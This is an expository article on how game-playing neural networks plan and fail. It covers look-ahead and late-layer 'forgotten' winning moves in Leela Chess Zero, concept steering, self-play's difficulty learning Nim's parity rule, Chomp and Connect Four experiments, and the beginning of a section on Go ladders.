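Planning inside a network has been explained more fully in studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. These studies also show that such planning doesn't require self-play, because the networks learned from rewards for solving puzzles, with no opponent and no tree search to imitate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them. Their probes predicted each box's route much better from the activations than from the raw board, and the plans improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving. Adding the probes' patterns to the last layer's activations made the network send a box by a longer route in 81% of test levels, compared with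 4% for random patterns. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read such plans directly from certain groups of activations, without a probe. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, cuts back paths that meet obstacles, and suppresses weaker paths in favour of the strongest one left. When the researchers erased what 37 of these groups had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 41%, compared with 11% for 37 other groups. There is no comparable account of how Leela's network constructs a line of play.

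### A reason the network does not output

A chess player asked to justify the knight move might say, "If the pawn takes, my rook goes to h4 with checkmate." Leela's network appears to compute at least part of this line and use it to choose the move, but its policy contains only a probability for each possible move.

Look-ahead is an unusual kind of implicit strategy because players can name a future move, while many of the patterns researchers find in activations are hard to express in chess terms. By Steiner's test, activations on h4 that represent the rook move would be an explicit representation while the network is processing this position.

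A developer could attach the probe to Leela and show the square it predicts for the third move beside each recommended move. On puzzles like these, the prediction would usually be right. But the probe always picks a square, even when the network has not looked ahead, so a user could mistake an arbitrary prediction for the reason Leela recommended the move.

The developer could test a particular explanation by removing the information about the rook move and seeing whether the knight move becomes less likely. Even if it does, the developer would still not know how the network evaluated the line or what else influenced the knight move's probability. The recommended move may also differ from the first move of the predicted line, because Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which the network represents the winning line but prefers a different first move.

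## Leela Chess Zero: correct solutions found and then discarded

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela's network solves, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann and colleagues, examines puzzles that the same network gets wrong. In thousands of these, the winning move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final policy.

### A policy from every layer

Normally only the last layer's activations reach the policy head. The logit lens reads a policy from an earlier layer by passing that layer's activations to the policy head as though the later layers had contributed nothing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique for language models in 2020.

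Each layer of Leela's network has an attention step followed by an MLP. In outline, it computes

h′ = N( r·h + attention(h) )

h(new) = N( r·h′ + MLP(h′) )

where r is a fixed number and N rescales each square's list of activations. To read layer 9, the researchers set the attention and MLP terms to zero in every layer after it. They kept the rescaling, because the policy head learned to work with activations that had gone through it.

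The policy head was not trained to decode layer 9, so the lens could have produced noise. The researchers checked this by playing the layers' policies against each other, always choosing the move with the highest probability. Each pair played 400 games, two from each of 200 openings. The policy read from the network's input, before any of the 15 layers, had an Elo rating of 351. The rating reached 993 at layer 5 and rose by only 89 points over the next five layers. It then climbed to 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at the output of layer 14, the last layer.

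The early policies are weak but not random. On average, they are about as decisive as the final policy, although they favour different moves. Through the middle layers, the ranking of the legal moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking. So the network keeps reordering the moves rather than settling on a favourite early and growing more certain.

In one puzzle that the network solves, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then checkmating with a rook. The policy read from the input ranks queen moves highest, and the policies read from the first few layers rank captures highest. At layers 9 and 10, the top move is a check that loses the queen for nothing. At layer 12, it is a quiet rook move, with a probability of 51.7%. The knight sacrifice becomes the top move at layer 13 and ends with a probability of 87.5%.

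### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, Leela ranks the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles "forgotten".

Their main example is a checkmate in two moves. Black's queen captures a piece on f1 with check, and Black can give checkmate on the next move. Every other move leaves Black losing badly. These are the probabilities at several stages:

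| Stage | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen takes h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

Without search, the network would retreat the queen to c8 and lose. Its next two choices, moving the queen or the rook to d7, are also quiet moves.

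At layer 0, the four possible queen captures share almost all the probability. This looks like a simple bias toward captures that happens to include the correct move, so the early rows are not evidence that the network had found the checkmate. Layer 12 is better evidence, because by then the other captures have almost no probability.

To collect more cases, the researchers searched the Lichess puzzles with the filters from the look-ahead study, which remove puzzles that a tiny network solves easily. They also kept only puzzles that the full network can finish once the correct first move and the reply have been played, meaning that it gives each of the solver's remaining moves a probability above 50%. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that passed the same filters and that the network solved.

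In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct first moves are checks. The network instead chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are checkmates in two, which require very little look-ahead.

The final layer discards many of the correct solutions, mostly through its MLP. After layer 13, the correct move is the favourite in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The final layer's attention step raises this to 63.4%, and the MLP then reduces it to zero, since forgotten puzzles are by definition ones the full network gets wrong. Yet the final layer also adds about 600 Elo points to the network's playing strength, so it can't simply be a faulty part that the developers should remove.

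### Look-ahead in the puzzles the network fails

One explanation may be that look-ahead fails in these positions and earlier layers favour the right move by luck. For a puzzle to count as forgotten, only one of many intermediate policies has to be right, and most of the solutions begin with a capture, which early layers tend to favour anyway.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square where the solver's second move lands (the third move of the line) had the same pattern of effects as in solved puzzles. The effect faded after layer 11, as the information passed to the first move's square. They also used a stricter criterion, counting look-ahead as present only if this patch did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Of the puzzles they could test, 85.9% met it.

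One attention share in the head carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0% in the checkmate example. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing this share had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 shares. Probes identified the later move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

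These results show that information about the winning line is present and still raises the correct move's final probability, but not that look-ahead put the move on top earlier. To test this, the researchers cut the connection and read the policy at layer 13 with the logit lens. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was the favourite at that layer. The move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other shares instead. Also cutting a second head's matching share raised the rate from 29.9% to 44.4%.

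These percentages are lower bounds, because information may reach the first move's square by other routes. Even so, luck or simple heuristics may explain the right answer in many of the 8,648 puzzles. The count is best read as the number of times an earlier layer had the right answer. The network worked the answer out in fewer puzzles, and nobody has measured exactly how many.

### What the value output predicts

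The network's policy and value outputs seem to contradict each other in forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy prefers. In the checkmate example, the value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen takes on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

But the comparison uses positions reached after the correct move. For the original puzzle positions, the network's value output also fails to indicate the win. In the example, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. Over all the forgotten puzzles, the average predicted chance of winning is 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it.

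So the two outputs roughly agree about any one position, and the disagreement appears only when the network gets to see the position one move later. A standard equation in reinforcement learning describes how the outputs should fit together. If V(s) is the chance of winning from position s when a player follows policy π, then

V(s) = π(m₁)·V(s after m₁) + π(m₂)·V(s after m₂) + …

with one term for each legal move. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side from the network's own outputs and got an average of 23.0% on forgotten puzzles, close to the 21.6% that the value output gave directly. More than half comes from the winning move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a 75.7% chance of winning:

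0.169 × 0.757 ≈ 0.128

The value output therefore approximates the winning chances of a player who picks moves at random in proportion to the policy. Such a player usually misses the winning move, so the value is low.

### A late shift towards safe play

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the researchers suspected that its late layers favour safety. They measured this with terms from Stockfish 8's written evaluation formula. For each layer and each term c, they calculated how much the layer's policy would change the term on average:

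Δc = π(m₁)·[c(after m₁) − c(before)] + π(m₂)·[c(after m₂) − c(before)] + …

Suppose there are two legal moves, a quiet one that improves the king safety score by 10 centipawns and an attacking one that worsens it by 30. If a layer gives the quiet move a probability of 25% and the attacking move 75%, its Δc is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 30 = −20. If another layer reverses those probabilities, its Δc is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, which means it favours king safety more. Unlike a probe, Δc measures how the moves a layer favours would affect king safety.

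The researchers applied this method to 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The policies from about layer 11 onwards put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Playing strength rises steeply over the same layers, so caution probably helps in most games. A player who gives up a queen without a clear reason usually loses. The researchers propose that the network has learned a general preference for safe moves, which they call a safety prior, and that this preference overrides look-ahead in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins. The timing fits this explanation, but many other things also change in the last layers.

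### Steering against caution

For better evidence, the researchers changed the network's preferences and observed which moves it chose. They calculated the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's Δc for a given concept. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions, not puzzles, and over all 64 squares. Then they added a multiple of it to the activations on every square:

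h(new) = h(old) + α·L·v

Here v is the direction, a vector of 768 numbers with length 1, and L is the average length of the layer's activation vectors. A negative α reduces the concept's influence on the network. This technique is called concept steering.

The largest effect came from steering the network at layer 13, with α = −0.5, to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, so the gain does not come from tuning to the test. The steered network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but failed 129 it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less.

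Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. These percentages imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, or roughly 40% of the network's failures. Since steering also solved puzzles that no layer had solved, it does more than restore discarded answers. It makes bold moves more likely in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often checks, captures and sacrifices. A player who became more reckless might also score better on puzzles while losing more games.

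Sandmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that a concept such as "opponent threats" only identifies certain kinds of move. They measured how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished these moves better were also somewhat better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three concepts about threats and the opponent's king worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The safety of the player's own king, the most literal measure of caution, worked only slightly better than predicted, and steering with it helped only in the last layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for an aversion to the opponent's threats in the late layers than for a general preference for safety.

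An experiment on an early layer supports the idea of an override. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 of the forgotten puzzles in the general set. The logit lens, applied to the later layers, showed that the correct move's probability hardly changed until near the end of the network, with about three quarters of the improvement appearing in the final layer. If steering had helped the network find better solutions, the improvement should have appeared earlier.

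### Whether the training target is to blame

Leela's policy learns to match the share of visits each move receives in a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search in self-play tended to overlook these sacrifices, a network that learned its training target accurately would give them a low probability, and the fault would lie in the target.

The researchers tested this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favored the solution.

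They also compared the policies at layer 13 and at the output with this target, using the same measure of error as in training. The layer 13 policy was closer to the target in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The final layer usually moves the policy towards what the search would find, but in forgotten puzzles it usually moves the policy away.

This rules out the target as the cause, but training as a whole may still be responsible. The forgotten positions most likely never occurred in the training games. The weights are a compromise between the positions that did occur, so a bias toward safe moves that helps in thousands of ordinary positions can survive even if it fails in a few unusual ones. Sandmann and colleagues accept this reading and describe the safety prior as sensible for the training positions and wrong only where the network applies it to other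 kinds of positions.

### What tree search repairs

Leela normally plays with tree search, which can correct the policy. In the checkmate example, the capture on f1 has a prior of only 5.8%, but the search needs to try it just once to get a value (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing) of about +1.00, compared with −0.99 for the retreat to c8. The search then keeps returning to the capture.

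The researchers gave the engine different search budgets, counted in positions, and recorded how often it played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles. They compared the normal engine with one that takes its policy from layer 13:

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
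| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search corrects nearly all the errors, but the final layer increases the amount of search needed. The normal engine needs 32 positions to do about as well as the modified one does with 8. On the puzzles that the network already solved, the modified engine scored 76.7% with a single position, compared with 100% for the normal engine, but it reached 98.6% with 8. A full-strength engine searches far more than 2,048 positions for a move in a serious game, so its users would seldom see these mistakes.

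The repair depends on the value output being accurate for the position after the winning move. The self-play search missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, and in most of these the value output rated the position after the correct move as lost. The search therefore visited that position only a few times and was unlikely to correct the error.

### Predicting moves from a known algorithm

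The forgotten puzzles show that Leela's network often fails to play a checkmate in two even when it represents the checkmating line. A reader could not predict this from the look-ahead study alone, because finding an algorithm inside a network and showing that it influences the output does not reveal how strongly its result will affect the policy. To predict the move, a researcher would also need to know what else contributes to the policy and how strongly. Nor does a wrong move prove that the network failed to find the right one.

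In the checkmate example, the line decoded from the activations gives no reason for the retreat to c8. "The late layers prefer safety" gives a reason, but it is still partly a commentator's description. The researchers have not identified the computation inside the last layers that favours the quiet move. Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they measure only the position immediately after a move. The researchers also chose to call these terms "safety".

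Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, across several sizes and generations. Their ablation and steering experiments used only one network, so the cause could differ in the others. They cite similar findings in language models, where misleading examples in a prompt can displace a correct answer that can be read from earlier layers. A language model that answers without search has no equivalent of Leela's tree search to correct the mistake.

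## Nim: a simple winning rule that self-play fails to learn

Leela's network discards some winning moves it has found. In Nim, a much simpler game, AlphaZero-style programs often don't find the winning move at all, although a person can learn the complete strategy in a few minutes.

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves in every position. Chess isn't impartial, because White can't move Black's pieces.

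### The nim-sum

Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901. To apply it, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below another, and counts the ones in each column. A column with an odd number of ones gives a 1 in the nim-sum, and a column with an even number gives a 0. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
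| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. In mathematical notation, 1 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 7 ⊕ 9 = 9. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making it zero.

Making the nim-sum zero here means changing the 8s digit and the 1s digit of one heap. This would turn a heap of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 into 8, 10, 12, 14 or 0 respectively. Only the last change makes the heap smaller, so the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, the nim-sum is already zero and the player to move loses.

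The rule works because every move changes at least one binary digit of one heap, which changes the same digit of the nim-sum. So no move leads from zero to zero. From any other nim-sum, a player can reach zero by reducing a heap that has a 1 in the leftmost column where the nim-sum has a 1. Changing that 1 to a 0 makes the heap smaller, however the digits to its right change. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who leaves zero every time eventually takes the last counter.

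This rule is an explicit strategy that a person can apply with pencil and paper. It also gives researchers the right answer for every position, which nobody has for chess.

### Training on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games* (2022), which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2026, Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. The smallest game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Larger versions added a heap of 11 and then one of 13.

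The network took the board as a string, with a 1 for each remaining counter, a 0 for each removed counter and a −1 between heaps. It was an LSTM, which processes its input one item at a time and stores information about earlier items. Zhou and Riis chose it because an LSTM can, in theory, track whether a count is odd or even.

The program's Elo rating, based on matches against its own earlier versions, rose quickly with five heaps and slowly with six. With seven, it stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. The researchers then checked the value output against the nim-sum. They used every position in the five-heap game and 10,000 random positions in each of the others:

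| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions that are wins for the player to move | Value output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | About 50% |

The third column, which follows from the nim-sum, makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. A network that rated every five-heap position as a win would also be right 90% of the time, so this score alone doesn't show that the value output had learned anything. With seven heaps, the same answer would be right about 94% of the time if the sample was representative. The trained network did much worse because its values were close to zero, with nearly random signs.

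With five heaps, the learned policy preferred a winning move far more often than a random policy did, but with seven, the difference almost disappeared.

In the five-heap starting position, the policy gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. If the first player mistakenly takes two counters from the heap of seven, the heaps become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, with a nim-sum of 11. The only winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight, a losing move.

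Search didn't correct this mistake. After more than 4 million simulations, over a thousand times the number of positions in the game, the winning move had received only 0.00021% of the visits, or about nine. The value output correctly rated taking eight as terrible, but it probably misjudged the position after the winning move. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, the search needs an accurate value for that position to keep returning to it.

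In a six-heap position where the policy was also wrong but less confident, the search recovered. The winning move's share of the visits rose from 0.29% after 1,024 simulations to 99.1% after 4 million. The seven-heap starting position has three winning moves, which reduce the 9 to 6, the 11 to 4 or the 13 to 2. The policy there was almost uniform, and after 4 million simulations the last two of these moves had only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits.

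These networks were small and were trained on eight processors, whereas AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. But they found that changing the training settings helped little and that adding LSTM layers made training less stable.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery to describe the contrast between the starting position and the position one move later. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent when the game begins from the normal starting position. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion can be ignorant of many positions if its own moves keep the game from reaching them.

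Their extreme example is the board [2, 1, …, 1], with one heap of two counters and, say, 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two, and a program needs to know only that move to be a champion at this game. Every later turn removes one heap of one, so the opponent takes the first of the 100 and the first player takes the last.

An expert must also know how to play if the players leave the heap of two until later. If the number of single counters left is even, the winning move takes both counters from the heap of two. If it is odd, the winning move takes just one. The program therefore has to distinguish 57 single counters from 58, although it would never need to if it always opened correctly.

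The five-heap program played like a champion as first player, at least on its opening move. In self-play it nearly always opened by removing the heap of nine, so it probably had little practice at punishing a different opening. Its Elo rating wouldn't reveal this gap, because the rating came from games against earlier versions of the same program. In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis said that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

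### Why parity is hard to learn

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which records whether a count is odd or even. For a string of n zeros and ones, it is

P(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) mod 2

Suppose that 100 heaps each contain either no counters or one, with equal probability, and that someone covers one heap. Whatever the other 99 contain, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, so seeing 99% of the board gives no information about who is winning. In chess, a player who sees all but one square can usually make a good guess about who is winning.

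Training normally depends on such partial information. A chess network can learn to evaluate material first and king safety later. In the Nim example, a formula that uses 99 heaps predicts the winner no better than one that uses none, so training has no early success to build on. Positions from self-play are less evenly distributed, and a network may find some regularities in them that are useful but are not the winning rule.

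A network can still represent parity. Let hidden unit hₖ output 1 if at least k of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Then

P(x) = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + …

With three ones in the input, the first three units output 1 and the rest output 0, so the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four ones, the result is 0. People can write these weights by hand, but training has to find them or others that produce the same outputs.

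Riis (2024) proved in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a network cannot represent the strategy for every board as the number of heaps grows if its depth is fixed and its weights and thresholds stay within fixed limits. The proof uses boards much like [2, 1, …, 1], where choosing between taking one counter and taking two requires parity. The theorem does not apply to the small network above, because its thresholds grow with the number of inputs. Ordinary networks are not bound by these limits either, so the theorem does not explain why a particular one fails to learn Nim.

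Self-play also supplies unreliable labels. In early games both players make many mistakes, so a position labelled as a win may really be lost. Riis gives an idealised formula for this kind of noise. If each of L moves independently reverses the result with probability ε, the final result matches the correct one with probability

(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᴸ) / 2

At ε = 0.01 and L = 50, the formula gives about 68%. For random seven-heap games, which last about 16 moves, it gives 51% at ε = 0.1. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. In separate experiments, Zhou and Riis found that even a modest rate of wrong labels could reduce a network to guessing the parity of moderately long strings.

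This breaks the cycle by which AlphaZero improves. When the policy and value are both uninformative, the search has no basis for preferring one move to another unless it reaches the end of the game. Otherwise, its visit shares are little better than the policy they are supposed to correct, and training on them leaves the next policy about as uninformative.

### Separating the network from the training method

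Either the network or the self-play procedure could have caused these failures, so Zhou and Riis changed one at a time. In one experiment, they kept the search and self-play the same but replaced the network with two lookup tables, which stored a separate policy and value for every position.

On five heaps, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the network's policy. Self-play and search had therefore produced good training targets for most positions, but the network had not learned them well. Zhou and Riis conclude that the main difficulty is getting a network to learn parity. This is persuasive for five heaps, where the program can visit most of the 3,840 positions. But a table has no information about unvisited positions, so the result does not show that self-play would produce good targets on much larger boards.

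In the other experiment they kept the network but changed the game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left in their heaps lost. The best strategy is to remove one counter at a time, which gives a player as many turns as possible. Within ten rounds of training, the policy gave these moves a much higher probability than the alternatives for both players.

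This shows that the program and its representation of the board can work. It is weaker evidence that parity is the only obstacle, because the new game is easier in every way, and taking one counter is correct in every position.

Riis trained networks on correct answers instead of through self-play. The game had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, and the networks received the heap sizes in binary. Riis labelled a million examples with every winning move and used 80% of them for training. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. After up to 200 passes through the training data, a network that saw only the current position chose a winning move in about 8% of new positions. A rough calculation suggests that a random legal move would win about 7% of the time, since about 10 of some 150 legal moves win.

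This experiment used no search and no wrong labels, so the failure comes from the network and the way it was fitted to the examples. However, Riis reports only one run on one board size, and a different type of network might learn the rule. For example, a network that reads one heap at a time only needs to keep a running nim-sum, replacing its stored number s with s ⊕ x when it reads a heap of x counters. Riis proved that such a network can play perfectly but did not train one. Zhou and Riis's LSTM read its input in sequence, but it also had to work out the binary digits from single counters and learn from self-play.

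### A chess position that imitates Nim

Chess sometimes requires similar counting, especially in endings where a player would prefer not to move. Zhou and Riis composed a position in which whoever has to move on the right side of the board loses. On the left side, the pawn moves imitate a version of Nim with heaps of three and two, where a player can take at most two counters per turn. White wins by pushing a pawn from c3 to c4, which corresponds to taking one counter from the heap of three and leaves two equal heaps.

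In this position, the policy of a large convolutional Leela network put 50.4% of its probability on a losing move, a2 to a4, and only 20.7% on the winning pawn move. But the network's value output gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the correct move and 18.4% after a2 to a4, and the search found the correct move after examining just three positions.

The policy's error is similar to those in Nim, but the consequences are much smaller because the value output is accurate and the game tree is small. The position shows that a network can be highly skilled at a game and still have a poor policy where the choice depends on counting spare moves. A single composed position can't show how often parity causes mistakes in chess.

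### Showing the network the previous position

The best move in Nim depends only on the current heaps. Riis nevertheless found that a network learned winning moves much more easily when its input also included the previous position.

Suppose that a player has left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and that the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. This changes the nim-sum to 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. To restore zero, the player must replace some heap n with n ⊕ 1. For the heaps of 3, 4 and 6, this gives 2, 5 and 7 respectively. Only the 2 is smaller than the heap it replaces, so the player reduces the 3 to 2, leaving 2, 4 and 6, whose nim-sum is zero.

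With this method, the player has to find the change in one heap and quickly check the others, but doesn't have to compute parity over the whole board. In Kirsh's terms, the second board makes the required information easier to extract. This works only because the player knows that the previous nim-sum was zero. If it was some other number, copying the change restores that number and doesn't produce a winning move. The method can therefore help a player who is already winning to keep winning, but it can't find the winning first move from an arbitrary position.

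In the 20-heap experiment, the network with two boards chose a winning move in 20.9% of test positions after one pass through the data, 53.8% after 23 passes, 98.9% after 67, and eventually 99.998%. After 23 passes, all but two of its 46,206 errors were wrong only in the last binary digit of the change.

Riis trained this network on correct answers and on positions where the previous nim-sum was always zero, so the result does not show that an AlphaZero-style program would discover the method through self-play.

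Riis also tested recovering parity from a single board by playing out complete games. If both sides always take one counter, the first player takes the last one exactly when the total is odd, which reveals the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Three other fixed ways of playing supply enough information to calculate the remaining digits. After training to imitate all four, a network correctly classified 2,000 test positions as wins or losses, although two of its imitations gave the wrong result for about a quarter of them. With only the one-counter method, it recognised 53.6% of the wins, as expected because 8 of the 15 possible non-zero nim-sums are odd. Playing out the moves produces the parity, so the network never has to calculate it in one pass.

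### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested extra boards in actual self-play on Chomp, another impartial game. Chomp is played on a rectangular grid. A player picks a square and removes it along with every square below it, to its right, or both, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. They also studied Connect Four, which is not impartial because each player has their own discs. They had a perfect solver for both games.

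They compared ordinary AlphaZero-style training with two changes. One gave the network the three most recent boards, which they tried only in Chomp. The other added the solver's best moves to the training targets through an extra term in the loss:

loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × (mismatch with the solver's moves)

Self-play and search remained the same. The table shows how often each program's moves agreed with the solver, in 60 full games and in a few dozen sampled positions:

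| Game | Training | Agreement in full games | Games without a mistake | Agreement in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Ordinary | 60.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| | Extra boards | 48.3% | 0 | 17.6% |
| | Solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Ordinary | 47.4% | 0 | 40.0% |
| | Extra boards | 46.3% | 0 | 28.6% |
| | Solver's moves | 100% | 60 | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 78.5% | 0 | 58.9% |
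| | Solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 | 76.8% |

The extra boards did not help, and they seem to have worsened performance on the 9×10 board. Kong and colleagues argue that this does not contradict Riis. A player can see which heap a Nim move changed by comparing two boards, but a Chomp move can remove a large block, and the same comparison reveals no simple quantity for the next player to restore. The two studies also trained their networks differently, which may partly explain the different results.

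Ordinary training worked on square Chomp boards. In the games that Kong and colleagues examined on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program made the right move whenever it could win. The winning strategy on a square board is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, leaving two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for rectangular boards, and there the program's first move was wrong in every full game. So impartial games are not always hard for self-play, and the failure on rectangular boards doesn't mean that the program missed a short rule like the nim-sum.

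The solver's moves helped in both games. On the 10×11 Chomp board, they produced a program close to Zhou and Riis's champion. It made no mistakes in 60 games from the starting position, but it made mistakes in six of 35 sampled positions. In a conference abstract, Kong and colleagues describe the Connect Four program as near-perfect, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. This remedy requires an existing perfect player, so it cannot show what self-play would discover alone.

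Kong and colleagues also measured how often a player won from a position that the solver rated as lost. With ordinary training, this happened in 14.4% of lost positions in Connect Four, but in only 3.1% and 4.3% on the two Chomp boards. Such wins would train the value output on wrong labels. The programs measured were fully trained, and the rate was probably higher earlier in training. Still, wrong labels were rarer in Chomp, where the ordinary program agreed with the solver less often, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

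### Unlearned rules and unreadable ones

The seven-heap network probably has not learned the nim-sum rule in any form, readable or not, so better probes of its weights would not uncover it. Its policy chooses winning moves about as often as a random one, and its values barely distinguish winning positions from losing ones.

The five-heap network is harder to classify. It plays the starting position correctly but fails one move later, so it has not learned the general rule. It may have learned many separate responses to common positions, or partial regularities that work only in some positions. A researcher could decode all of these and still not obtain a short strategy that a person could apply.

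Riis's network with two boards is a better example of an implicit strategy. It plays correctly in almost every test position, but Riis did not identify how it represents the calculation. Its behaviour fits the method of restoring zero, and it probably doesn't simply calculate the nim-sum of the current heaps, because the network with one board failed. But its correct moves don't show which method it uses, since both lead to winning moves in these test positions.

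A false history could distinguish a network that calculates the nim-sum of the current heaps from one that copies the change made by the previous move. In a three-heap version of the experiment, the current heaps are 3, 4 and 6, and the winning move reduces the 3 to 2. A researcher could give the network 3, 6 and 6 as the previous heaps. The previous move would then appear to have made a change of 6 ⊕ 4 = 2, and a network that copies this change would reduce the 3 to 1 or the 6 to 4, both of which lose. A network that calculates the nim-sum would still reduce the 3 to 2.

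## Go networks: reading ladders and misjudging circular groups

Go has no known winning formula like the nim-sum, but it contains smaller problems that beginners solve with simple rules. One is the ladder, a forced chase across the board. The network of Leela Zero, a Go program closely modeled on AlphaGo Zero (and distinct from Leela Chess Zero), can judge ladders in simple cases. Another problem is whether a group of stones that forms a closed loop is safe. KataGo, a much stronger program, misjudged such groups so badly that an amateur could beat it. Both programs learn by self-play.

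### Liberties and ladders

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

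A ladder starts when the attacker puts a stone in atari. The defender extends to the last liberty, which gives the enlarged group two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, and the group is in atari again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the defender runs out of new liberties and loses every stone in the ladder. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is in the path, the chased group can connect to it and escape.

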